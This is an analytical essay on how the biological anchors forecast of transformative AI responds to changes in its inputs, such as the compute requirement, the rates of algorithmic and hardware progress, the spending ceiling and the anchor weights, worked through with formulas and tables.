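# How sensitive biological anchors forecasts of transformative AI are to their main inputs

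## What the model calculates and which inputs it takes

The biological anchors model forecasts when transformative AI will become affordable to build. Transformative AI is AI that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, released the model in 2020 in a long draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, with a spreadsheet and code. Nobody knew how much computation training such a system would take, so Cotra (2020) used reference points from nature, ranging from the workings of a single human brain to the whole evolution of animals with nervous systems.

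The report shaped much of the later discussion of AI timelines, but its headline date has not held up well. In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judged the date about twenty years too late and attributed most of the error to one badly estimated input. It is therefore useful to know which inputs change the date most, by how many years, and whether people who reasonably disagree about them would still reach similar conclusions.

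For each year, the model compares the compute needed to train transformative AI using that year's algorithms with the compute a developer could afford to put into one training run. Both are measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer). The compute requirement starts at a 2020 level and falls as researchers find better methods. The amount a developer could afford rises as hardware gets cheaper and developers spend more, and training becomes affordable when this amount passes the requirement.

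Cotra could not give a single number for the 2020 requirement, so she used a probability distribution. It is extremely wide, with thirteen orders of magnitude (a factor of ten trillion) between her lowest and highest central estimates. The model's probability for a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's affordable amount.

### The six anchors

An anchor is a hypothesis, based on a biological quantity, about how much computation training takes. Four of the six anchors also depend on horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs to get one useful training signal. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report, describes a subjective second as the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second, which for a reader is three to four words of text.

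- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and about age 32.
- The short-horizon neural network anchor is the cost of training a roughly brain-sized model that gets a useful signal every 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds.
- The medium-horizon neural network anchor is the cost of training the same kind of model when each signal takes between 17 minutes and 12 days of experience.
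- The long-horizon neural network anchor stretches that interval to between 12 days and 32 years.
- The genome anchor combines brain-like computing speed and a horizon of years with a far smaller model, one with only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 750 million).
- The evolution anchor is the computation performed in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

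The lifetime and evolution figures come from multiplication. Cotra assumed the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of a billion seconds. She raised that a thousandfold, partly because machine learning systems need much more data to learn than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. For evolution, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ FLOP per second, a rate based on the average ancestor being something like a nematode worm, and got 10⁴¹ FLOP.

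For the neural network and genome anchors Cotra used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP a model performs per subjective second, H is the horizon length and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training signals the model needs. A worked example in the report uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, and P on 3×10¹⁴ for the neural network anchors. With a horizon of one subjective year, about 3×10⁷ seconds, the product is roughly 2×10³⁸ FLOP. Her full calculation, which multiplies distributions rather than central values, gave the long-horizon anchor a median of 10³⁸.

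Cotra then lowered the probability of small compute requirements in all six distributions, because if 10²³ FLOP were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. By 2020, DeepMind had used about that much to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. She set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to about zero and reduced it for levels up to 10²⁷. This removed around 30% of the lifetime distribution and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and barely changed the others.

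Cotra's last step was to combine the six anchors, weighting each by the probability she gave it. These anchor weights ranged from 5% for the lifetime anchor to 30% for the medium-horizon anchor. She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six are too low, in which case the model assumes no transformative AI this century.

### The default inputs

Better algorithms shrink the compute requirement over time. Cotra gave each anchor its own halving time, which sets how fast the requirement falls, and its own algorithmic progress cap, which limits the total reduction. She reasoned that if the requirement is already low, there is less left to gain.

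| Anchor | Median compute requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Algorithmic halving time | Algorithmic progress cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3×10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
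| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Secondary accounts differ slightly from Cotra's text. For example, Epoch AI puts the short-horizon median at 10³² rather than 10³¹, and the long-horizon median at 10³⁷ rather than 10³⁸.

The affordability inputs are the same for every anchor. They start in 2025 because Cotra expected a rapid scale-up in training runs before then and slower growth afterwards. Dollar amounts are in 2020 dollars.

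| Input | Default value |
|---|---|
| Computation per dollar in 2025 | 4×10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Hardware price halving time | 2.5 years |
| Maximum computation per dollar | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Doubling time of that spending | 2 years |
| Spending ceiling | 1% of the largest national economy's annual output |
| Growth of that economy | 3% a year |

It helps to follow one path through these numbers. Take the median medium-horizon requirement, 3×10³⁴ FLOP, and start the clock in 2025. A billion dollars buys 4×10²⁶ FLOP, which falls short by a factor of 75 million. By 2035 computation is 16 times cheaper and spending has reached $32 billion, so the affordable amount is 2×10²⁹. Meanwhile five halvings have brought the requirement down to about 9×10³². The two meet around 2044. By then the spending ceiling has come into force: for an economy the size of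 the United States, about $21 trillion in 2020, it works out at some $430 billion. Better algorithms have cut the requirement roughly 800-fold, not quite as far as the cap allows. (This simplified version treats the cap and the ceiling as hard stops, with no gradual levelling-off beforehand.)

### What the median date means

The full model repeats that comparison across the mixture of anchors. Epoch AI lists the best-guess probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and 90% sometime after 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) later summarized the 2020 results as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

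That 50% point is usually called the median arrival year, which is a little misleading because the model estimates when the necessary computation becomes affordable. A post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar describes the output as the probability that this computation is attainable in a given year. The calculation does not consider whether a developer has suitable training data or chooses to pay for the run.

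Transformative AI could therefore arrive after developers can afford to train it, if regulation or some unforeseen bottleneck delays it. It could also arrive before then, because Cotra modelled one route, in which a developer trains a single very large model and then runs many copies of it, and researchers might find a cheaper one. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model overestimated the chance of arrival by early dates because of possible delays, and underestimated the chance by late dates because researchers would have had decades to find other routes. She did not think these two effects moved the forecast far from 2050, though. In the 2022 update, she recalled that the model's results had roughly matched her overall view at the time.

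### Two ways to test the inputs

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output, here the median arrival year, changes when its inputs change. An input matters a lot if a modest change in it moves the median by many years, or if its true value is so uncertain that large changes are plausible. An input can strongly affect the median and still contribute little to disagreement about the date if nobody disputes its value.

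Plausible ranges for this model's inputs are hard to settle. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the model, Cotra warned that many of the inputs were not pinned down well. She named horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty in the neural network anchors. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote her as saying that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. They also quote her as saying that her hardware price forecasts were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because industry specialists had studied the question and she had not consulted them.

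The simplest sensitivity test is to change one input, hold the others at their defaults, rerun the model and note how far the median moves. This one-at-a-time test takes little work and shows clearly which assumption caused the shift. But it only covers cases near the default values, and it cannot detect effects that depend on changing several inputs together.

In the medium-horizon path above, the rate of algorithmic progress and the cap on it interact in this way. If algorithms improve twice as fast, so that the requirement halves every year, the crossing date moves only from early 2044 to late 2043, because progress reaches the 1,000-fold cap. Raising the cap to 100,000-fold at the original rate does not change the date, because progress at that rate has not reached the old cap by 2044. Making both changes moves the crossing to about 2039, some five years earlier, an effect that would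 not show up if each input were tested separately.

A global sensitivity analysis is designed to catch this. The analyst gives every uncertain input a range or a probability distribution, draws thousands of combinations, runs the model on each one, and then divides the spread in the results among the inputs. A common measure of an input X's share is

Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the output, here the median arrival year. The numerator comes from fixing X at some value, averaging Y over all the other inputs, and seeing how much that average varies as X takes its different values. The denominator is the total variance of Y. A companion measure, the total effect, adds whatever X contributes through its interactions with other inputs, and so would pick up the joint effect of the rate and the cap. The price is that someone has to choose all the ranges, and the ranking of inputs can change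 with that choice.

Cotra's draft did not give ranges for every input. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, objected that the model uses single fixed values for the price halving time and the rate of algorithmic progress, which makes it overconfident. The wide range of dates it produces therefore comes mostly from uncertainty about the 2020 compute requirement, and almost none of it comes from uncertainty about the trends. Alexander credited Cotra with a sensitivity analysis "at least in spirit", because she discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers tools for changing them. He thought a formal analysis, with distributions instead of fixed values, might have shown how much depended on algorithmic progress.

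## What the arithmetic implies about each input

A formal analysis of the whole model requires a computer, but the main sensitivities can be found by hand if one fixed compute requirement replaces Cotra's probability distribution. The problem is then to find the date when affordable computation reaches that requirement.

### The waiting-time formula

Both quantities change by a roughly steady percentage each year, so on a logarithmic scale each one follows a straight line. Let R be the base-10 logarithm of the compute requirement at the start, and C the logarithm of the FLOP a developer can afford at the start. The gap between them, R − C, is a number of orders of magnitude. Better algorithms lower the requirement by *a* orders of magnitude a year. Cheaper hardware raises the affordable amount by *h* a year, and bigger budgets raise it by *s*. After t years the requirement is R − at and the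 affordable amount is C + (h + s)t. Setting them equal gives the wait:

t = (R − C) / (a + h + s)

If the gap is 8 orders of magnitude and the three trends together close 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is 20 years. If the requirement is ten times larger, the gap is 9 orders of magnitude and the wait is 22.5 years. In general, each additional order of magnitude in R adds 1/(a + h + s) years, however large the gap was. A tenfold error in the starting price of computation or in the starting budget changes the wait by the same amount, because C depends on both.

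A change in one of the rates, by contrast, moves the date more when the target is further away. If the trends close 0.41 orders a year instead of 0.4, a 20-year wait shortens by about half a year. With a gap of 16 orders, the wait is 40 years and the same change shortens it by about a year. Differentiating the formula shows that a small change in any of the three rates moves the date by t/(a + h + s) years per unit of change. This is because an extra 0.01 orders a year adds up to 0.01t orders over t years, and each order takes 1/(a + h + s) years to close.

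The date depends only on the sum of the rates, so someone who is optimistic about algorithms and pessimistic about hardware can arrive at the same year as someone with the opposite views. The reason the requirement falls doesn't affect the result either. A reviewer commenting under *Draft report on AI timelines* uses this to argue that people who expect data, rather than computation, to hold AI back can still use the model by putting more probability on very high requirements and replacing the algorithmic trend with the trend they expect in data gathering. In the formula, this means a larger R and a different *a*.

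### Years per order of magnitude

Each input's yearly rate, in orders of magnitude, is 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) divided by its halving or doubling time in years. An algorithmic halving time of 3 years gives an *a* of 0.100, a hardware price halving time of 2.5 years gives an *h* of 0.120, and a spending doubling time of 2 years gives an *s* of 0.151. Together they close the gap by about 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, or one order of magnitude every 2.7 years.

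That pace cannot last, because spending eventually reaches its ceiling and then grows only as fast as the economy. With 3% annual growth, *s* drops to 0.013, the total falls to about 0.23, and each order of magnitude takes 4.3 years.

If algorithms had also reached their cap, only hardware and economic growth would be left. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* (2023) combines them into a single rate of 1.35-fold a year, or one order of magnitude every seven to eight years. The post uses steady exponential rates, as the formula here does. An S-shaped curve would probably fit hardware prices better, according to the post, but it needs one more parameter that is hard to guess.

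### A base case of 10³⁵ FLOP

This example assumes a training requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020, about four times the 10³⁴·⁴ that Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) uses as the median of Cotra's anchors. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 3 years from 2020 onwards, with no cap. The other trends have their default values.

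By 2025 a dollar buys 4×10¹⁷ FLOP, so the billion-dollar run provides 4×10²⁶ FLOP, or about 10²⁶·⁶. Five years of better algorithms have reduced the requirement to 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP, which is still 7.9 orders of magnitude more than the run provides.

Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches the ceiling in 2042, at about $400 billion. Over those 17.3 years, the gap between the compute required and the compute the budget can buy shrinks by 6.4 orders of magnitude. Closing the remaining 1.5 orders takes another 6.3 years at the slower pace, until the second half of 2048, or about 2049. By then the requirement has fallen to 1.4×10³² FLOP, and $490 billion is just enough to buy that much compute.

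The crossing date depends on when algorithmic progress starts. Holding the requirement at its 2020 level until 2025, as in the previous section's medium-horizon path, adds half an order of magnitude to the gap and moves the crossing to about 2051.

Of the 7.9 orders of magnitude that separate the two quantities in 2025, hardware closes 2.8, spending 2.7 and algorithms 2.4. This split bears on the blogger Nostalgebraist's argument that Cotra's model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computation, would continue indefinitely. Alexander discusses the argument in his Astral Codex Ten post and replies that this was only one of many background assumptions.

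In the base case, the crossing comes in 2049. If hardware prices stop falling in 2025 and everything else continues, it moves to about 2074. If algorithms stop improving in 2025 instead, it moves to about 2066, and if budgets stay at $1 billion, it moves to about 2061. Nostalgebraist was right that the date depends heavily on hardware, but stopping either of the other two trends would also delay it by more than a decade.

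### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes each input in the base case separately. The changes to hardware prices apply from 2025.

| Input | Default | Changed to | Crossing date | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement in 2020 | 10³⁵ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP | 2044.3 | −4.3 |
| | | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2052.9 | +4.3 |
| Algorithmic halving time | 3 years | 2 years | 2043.5 | −5.1 |
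| | | 4 years | 2052.0 | +3.4 |
| Hardware price halving time | 2.5 years | 2 years | 2045.9 | −2.7 |
| | | 3 years | 2050.8 | +2.2 |
| Spending doubling time | 2 years | 1.5 years | 2048.6 | 0 |
| | | 2.5 years | 2048.6 | 0 |
| Economic growth | 3% a year | 4% a year | 2048.1 | −0.5 |
| | | 2% a year | 2049.1 | +0.5 |

Budgets close a third of the gap, but the entries for spending are zero because in all three versions spending reaches its ceiling before the crossing. From then on the budget is 1% of output, however quickly the developer got there. The calculation therefore gives the same date if it skips the growth phase. One percent of output in 2020 was $210 billion, which at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar would have bought 10²⁸·³ FLOP. Dividing the remaining gap of 6.7 orders of magnitude by 0.234 orders per year gives 28.6 years from 2020.

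The starting budget hardly matters either, for the same reason. A developer who spends $10 billion in 2025 reaches the spending ceiling sooner but still crosses in 2048.6, and one who spends only $100 million crosses about five months later. The height of the ceiling matters more, since halving it would delay the crossing by 1.3 years. Cotra's full model lets spending level off gradually, so the growth rate of spending would still have a small effect there. If the requirement is low enough for developers to afford before they reach the ceiling, spending growth has its full effect.

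Shortening the halving time for algorithmic progress by a year moves the forecast date further than lengthening it by a year, because the rate of progress is inversely proportional to the halving time. Going from 3 years to 2 adds 0.05 orders of magnitude a year to that rate, while going from 3 to 4 subtracts only half as much.

When the changes are equal in yearly orders of magnitude, the asymmetry reverses. Adding 0.05 to the algorithmic rate brings the crossing forward by five years, while subtracting 0.05, which lengthens the halving time to 6 years, delays it by almost eight years. The rates are in the formula's denominator, so each successive cut of the same size delays the crossing by more than the one before. Uncertainty about the rates therefore tends to produce a long tail of late dates.

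Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* fitted a trend to spending on AI chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It found that performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years, compared with 2.5 years in the model. If that pace held from 2025 onwards, the base-case crossing would move from 2049 to 2044. But three years of data are a weak basis for a two-decade forecast, and the figure depends heavily on Nvidia's prices because Nvidia accounted for most of the spending in that period.

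A tenfold cut in the requirement gives almost the same date as that faster hardware trend. So does an algorithmic halving time of 2.1 years instead of 3, as long as algorithmic progress does not reach its cap. With a 1,000-fold cap, the shorter halving time would bring the date forward by only about a year. By this comparison, a tenfold disagreement about the requirement is fairly modest.

That comparison matters because Cotra put most of her effort into estimating the 2020 requirement, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) notes. Her distribution for that requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

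The formula partly supports her priorities. Each order of magnitude shifts the date by 4.3 years, so a quantity that uncertain can spread the possible dates across most of a century, which is more than any plausible change in a single rate would do. But the rates needed more care than they got, because doubling the speed of algorithmic progress, to a halving time of 18 months, would bring the base-case crossing forward by eight years, and halving the speed would delay it by eight.

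### Why late dates move more than early ones

Suppose two forecasters disagree about algorithms. One expects the requirement to halve every 3 years and the other every 2. They agree about everything else, and both ignore the cap. How far apart their dates are depends on the requirement they have in mind:

| Requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Crossing with 3-year halving | Crossing with 2-year halving | Difference in years |
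|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 2027.4 | 2026.5 | 0.9 |
| 10³¹ | 2035.5 | 2033.7 | 1.8 |
| 10³⁵ | 2048.6 | 2043.5 | 5.1 |
| 10³⁸ | 2061.4 | 2054.1 | 7.3 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2074.3 | 2064.7 | 9.6 |

Apart from 10³⁵, these requirements are the medians of Cotra's lifetime, short-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors. The disagreement hardly matters at the lifetime level but amounts to almost ten years at the evolution level, although a cap would shrink the later differences.

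Part of the reason is that, in the formula, the gap between the faster and slower trends has more time to grow. The two forecasters' requirements differ by half an order of magnitude by 2030 and by one and a half by 2050. The spending ceiling strengthens the effect, because the forecaster with the slower trend makes up each order of magnitude in 2.7 years before 2042 but needs 4.3 years after that.

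The slowdown also widens the gap between the dates forecast by people who disagree about the requirement. Two people whose estimates of it differ by a factor of ten are 2.7 years apart if both expect the crossing in the 2030s, and 4.3 years apart if both expect it after 2042. Within either period, this gap does not grow with the wait, as it would if they disagreed about rates.

Epoch AI found the same pattern without forecasting prices and budgets separately. Its researchers extrapolated the total computation used in the largest training runs with the formula C(t) = C(0)e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. That computation had been doubling about every six months since the deep learning era began around 2010. The researchers assumed that this pace would eventually fall back towards the older one, a doubling about every 20 months. They simulated 10,000 paths, varying both growth rates and the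 date of the slowdown, and left out algorithmic progress.

On the central path, training runs pass the lowest of Cotra's anchors in August 2030, the median anchor in August 2046 and the highest in May 2072. The 95% intervals around these dates are 9, 21 and 32 years wide. As expected from the formula, the interval for the median anchor is lopsided, running from 2039, 7 years before the central date, to 2060, 14 years after it.

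The intervals widen for the same two reasons. The simulated paths spread out, from less than one order of magnitude in 2025 (10²⁵·³ to 10²⁶·¹ FLOP) to seven in 2050 (10³¹·⁸ to 10³⁸·⁹ FLOP). The central path also slows, taking 1.8 years to grow by an order of magnitude in the late 2020s, 3.5 years in the 2040s and 4 years in the 2070s. The intervals reflect only uncertainty about the growth of computation, because Epoch AI took Cotra's medians for the requirements as given.

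Alexander goes further in the Astral Codex Ten post, arguing that the choice between anchors with different horizon lengths matters little compared with the rates. He draws on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked forecasts by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, against data from Epoch AI. The comparison uses effective compute, which combines the computation a developer can afford with the efficiency of the algorithms, so its growth corresponds to a + h + s. The forecasts implied growth of 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), while the data showed 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude).

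Alexander describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes almost 22 years at the forecast pace and less than 12 at the measured pace. Correcting the rate therefore shortens the time by about ten years, which supports his claim that an error of this size can ruin the forecast.

He is less convincing when he dismisses the differences between anchors. He says that rates have "exponential effects", but on a logarithmic scale a faster rate only adds a fixed amount each year, and a larger requirement can offset it. The medians of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. That difference adds between 12 and 13 years at the forecast pace, a larger shift than the whole correction to the rate produces. At the measured pace it still adds almost seven years. Developers could not keep up the measured pace for long, because much of it comes from rising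 budgets. With spending at its ceiling and the other trends at Cotra's defaults, the same seven orders of magnitude would take 30 years.

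## The report's own test runs and the effect of anchor weights

Cotra was not sure of any of the six anchors, so her median depends on how she divided probability among them as well as on the waiting-time formula. A forecaster who was sure of one anchor would need only the formula.

### The aggressive and conservative runs

Cotra released three filled-in copies of her forecasting spreadsheet: one with her best guesses, one with aggressive inputs and one with conservative inputs. The best guesses give the median of 2052. In her sensitivity analysis, the most aggressive median she found plausible was 2040, and the most conservative was 2080.

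Each copy has its own entries for anchor weights, algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending. The forty-year gap between 2040 and 2080 therefore reflects these assumptions in combination and can't be attributed to any single input.

The previous section's base case, for example, crosses in 2048.6. A tenfold lower requirement, a 2-year algorithmic halving time and a 2-year hardware halving time, each applied separately, give shifts that add up to 12 years. Applied together, they bring the crossing forward by only 9 years, to 2039.7, because at the faster pace each order of magnitude takes 2.2 years to close instead of 4.3, so the tenfold cut in the requirement saves about half as much time.

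Pessimistic changes also compound. The separate delays from a tenfold higher requirement, a 4-year algorithmic halving time and a 3-year hardware halving time add up to 9.9 years, but making all three changes together delays the crossing by 11.6 years, to 2060. That is still twenty years before 2080, even though fairly modest optimism about three inputs, to the same degree as this pessimism, is enough to bring the crossing forward to 2040.

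### Each anchor taken alone

Cotra's report also has a chart with a separate probability curve for each anchor. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, interprets the chart as showing a high probability of transformative AI this century under essentially every anchor.

If one anchor has all the weight, the median arrival year is when affordable computation passes that anchor's median requirement, regardless of the distribution's width. The dates below use the default inputs, with each anchor's own algorithmic halving time and cap. Algorithmic progress starts in 2025, and all limits are hard stops.

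The probabilities in the table depend on the widths of the distributions. The calculation treats each requirement as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Cotra's curves vary in width and some are lopsided, but the simplified version comes close to her results. It gives 8% by 2030, 52% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, compared with her 8%, 46% and 78%. (Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give her 2050 figure as 46%; Epoch AI gives it as 47%.) The simplified version's median is 2049, and hers is 2052.

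| Anchor | Weight | Median year if it had all the weight | Probability by 2030 | Probability by 2049 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2029 | 55% | 98% | almost 100% |
| Short-horizon | 20% | 2037 | 20% | 86% | 99% |
| Genome | 10% | 2044 | 5% | 65% | 97% |
| Medium-horizon | 30% | 2044 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| Long-horizon | 15% | 2063 | under 1% | 23% | 78% |
| Evolution | 10% | 2078 | under 1% | 4% | 55% |
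| None of the six | 10% | not this century | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 2049 | 8% | 50% | 80% |

Changing only the anchor can move the median forecast by half a century. Karnofsky's reading holds well for five of the anchors, but the evolution anchor gives only a slightly better than even chance that transformative AI arrives this century.

The genome and medium-horizon anchors give the same year even though their requirements differ tenfold. Under Cotra's defaults, algorithmic progress is faster for the medium-horizon anchor, which closes the gap by 2044.

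Epoch AI's projections of the largest training runs, which leave out algorithmic progress, reach three anchors' median requirements by 2050 and five by 2060.

### Where the weights came from

Cotra started with the highest anchor, evolution, and gave about a 90% probability that its amount of computation, or less, would be enough. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than our ancestors' brains performed in one second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She also thought engineers could avoid some of evolution's waste, such as populations far larger than the search required and noisy signals of which animals were fittest. She could see a case for a 25% probability that no anchor is high enough, but not for 50%.

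Next, she assigned about 80% probability to the long-horizon anchor or something that needs less compute. She called the long-horizon anchor a "naive" default because it assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, today's kind of architecture and no shortcuts in training. She could understand someone choosing a probability closer to one third instead.

She then divided up the 80%:

- The lifetime anchor got 5%, because machines need many more examples than people do and because markets would have badly mispriced AI if it were right.
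- The short-horizon anchor got 20%. Several researchers had told her it was plausible that learning to predict what happens next would account for most of the cost of training.
- The genome anchor got 10%. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network as compact as a genome. If they could, training a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does should have cost about $2 million, and nobody had managed it. She found the anchor more useful as a hint about how much of the training must involve long horizons.
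- The medium-horizon anchor got 30%, the largest share. She expected that techniques such as breaking long tasks into parts could shorten a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude.

This left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and, out of the original 90%, 10% for the evolution anchor. The weights on these two anchors, which require the most compute, are what remained after she set the others, so they depend heavily on the 80% and 90% she chose at the start.

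### How the weights move the median

The model combines the anchors with a weighted average:

P(t) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(t)

Here wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, and Fᵢ(t) is the probability that training is affordable by year t, given that anchor i is right. The median is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose a forecaster moves a share d of the weight from anchor i to anchor j. In the old median year, the total probability changes by d(Fⱼ − Fᵢ). If the total is rising by f a year at that point, the median moves earlier by about

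d(Fⱼ − Fᵢ) / f

years. For example, take one anchor that gives 30% by the median year and another that gives 80%, with a total rising by 2 percentage points a year. Moving 10 points of weight from the slower anchor to the faster one adds 5 points to the total, so the median comes 2.5 years earlier.

Cotra's total rises at about that pace, from roughly 46% in 2050 to 50% in 2052, so the same change would also move her median by about 2.5 years. Any given change in the total moves the median further when the forecast's curve is flatter, so disagreements about weights matter more.

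In the simplified version, where the total probability rises by about 1.6 percentage points a year, moving 10 points of weight from the long-horizon to the short-horizon anchor brings the median forward by about four years. Taking those points from the medium-horizon anchor instead brings it forward by less than two years. Moving 10 points from the genome anchor to the medium-horizon anchor delays the median by only about four months, because the two anchors give similar probabilities by 2049.

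The approximation works only for small changes. If a forecaster puts all the weight on the short-horizon anchor, the approximation gives a shift of 23 years, but the actual shift is 12 years, from 2049 to 2037. The estimate is too large because it uses the slope of the old mixture, and the short-horizon curve rises about twice as fast over those years.

Larger changes to the weights can still move the median substantially, even within the limits Cotra considered reasonable. If the probability that no anchor is high enough rises from 10% to 25%, and the other weights shrink in proportion, the simplified median moves from 2049 to 2056. If that probability is 50% or more, the model has no median this century.

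Her other starting judgment matters more. If the long-horizon anchor and all the anchors that require less compute get one third of the weight instead of 80%, and the difference goes to the evolution anchor, the median moves to 2070. Also putting 25% on "none of the six" moves it to about 2076. So the weights alone can account for most of the shift to her conservative median of 2080.

Moving the forecast to 2040 by changing only the weights is harder. It requires shifting all of the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors' combined 45% weight to the short-horizon anchor, raising its weight to 65%.

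Cotra also pointed out that shorter horizons should become more likely over time. Techniques for avoiding long-horizon training need infrastructure and experience, so they are more likely to work in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. If 10 percentage points of weight moved from the long-horizon to the medium-horizon anchor by the late 2040s, the median would come a little over two years earlier.

Forecasters sometimes choose anchor weights to account for more than their beliefs about the anchors. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn warned readers to mostly ignore his personal anchor weights and look at the final distribution, because he had adjusted the weights to allow for wars, pandemics and other things that the model leaves out. Two forecasters with different weights may therefore appear to disagree about training computation when they actually disagree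 about the chance of a war.

### Why low-weight anchors matter mainly in the tails

An anchor cannot add more to the total probability than its weight. By 2049 the lifetime anchor contributes 4.9 of its possible 5 percentage points, so lowering its requirement would have almost no effect on the median. The evolution anchor contributes only 0.4 points by then, so even making its requirement infinite would delay the median by only about three months.

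A tenfold error in either anchor, whether too high or too low, moves the median by three months or less. The same error in the medium-horizon anchor moves it by about two and a half years, because that anchor has more weight and its probability is changing quickly around the median date. Very large changes can have a bigger effect. If the evolution anchor's requirement turned out to be so low that developers could easily afford it by 2049, that anchor would add nearly 10 percentage points to the total probability and bring the median forward by about six years.

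Small weights matter more in the tails of the forecast. The lifetime anchor has only 5% of the weight but contributes almost 3 percentage points of the 8% probability that transformative AI arrives by 2030. Moving all of its weight to the slowest anchors would cut that probability by about a third, to roughly 5%, and delay the median by about three years.

The simplified version gives a 20% chance that training does not become affordable by 2100. Half of that comes from the 10% weight on none of the six anchors, and 4.5 percentage points come from the evolution anchor.

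### The cost of evolution's environment

Cotra's evolution anchor counts only the computation in animals' brains. Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* (2022) objects that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, because neurons respond to what happens around them. Similarly, a program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a network. Sempere was unsure how detailed the simulated environment would have to be and thought the error from leaving it out could be many orders of magnitude.

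Cotra's report had considered the computation needed to run a model's training environment. In a passage quoted by commenters on Sempere's post, she says that text, images and video take negligible computation to supply, and that running a video game takes about as much as running the agent that plays it. She thought the model would probably account for most of the computation even in a rich simulated world, though she was less sure of this. She also believed engineers could improve on evolution fairly easily, but she did not lower the evolution anchor's requirement to reflect this, partly to make up for computation she might have missed.

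One commenter tried to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the environment. If the brains take 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second, another 4×10²⁴ for the environment would raise the total by only 40%. This extra computation is roughly equivalent to a high-end graphics card for every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface, which might be enough for a detailed physical simulation, particularly if it is concentrated where the animals are. But a graphics card for each of the 10²¹ worms would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude.

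Sempere replied that objects and animals cross the boundaries between squares, which makes the work harder to divide, and that the simulated world has to stay consistent. Another commenter added that the compute needed to simulate an environment might not fall as fast as the compute needed for machine learning. The model, however, applies one rate of algorithmic progress to the anchor's whole compute requirement.

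Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to quantify the objection. They took two of Sempere's examples, the video game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, and calculated the compute needed to run each for a billion years on the necessary hardware. The results, 5×10²⁷ and 4×10²⁹ FLOP, are negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP. They are only weak evidence that simulating the environment takes little compute, though, because neither system has to track the surroundings of 10²¹ animals. Ahuja and Schmidt gave up trying to improve on these figures because they could not establish how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence, and a smaller, invented world would no longer be based on what evolution actually did.

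The other estimates Ahuja and Schmidt collected differ by many orders of magnitude. An estimate based on simulating every molecule is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ege Erdil's calculation, based on the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the physical limits of computing, gives 10⁴⁵. Ahuja and Schmidt's own version uses the much lower energy efficiency of the human body and gives 2×10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure. Like hers, it probably leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment.

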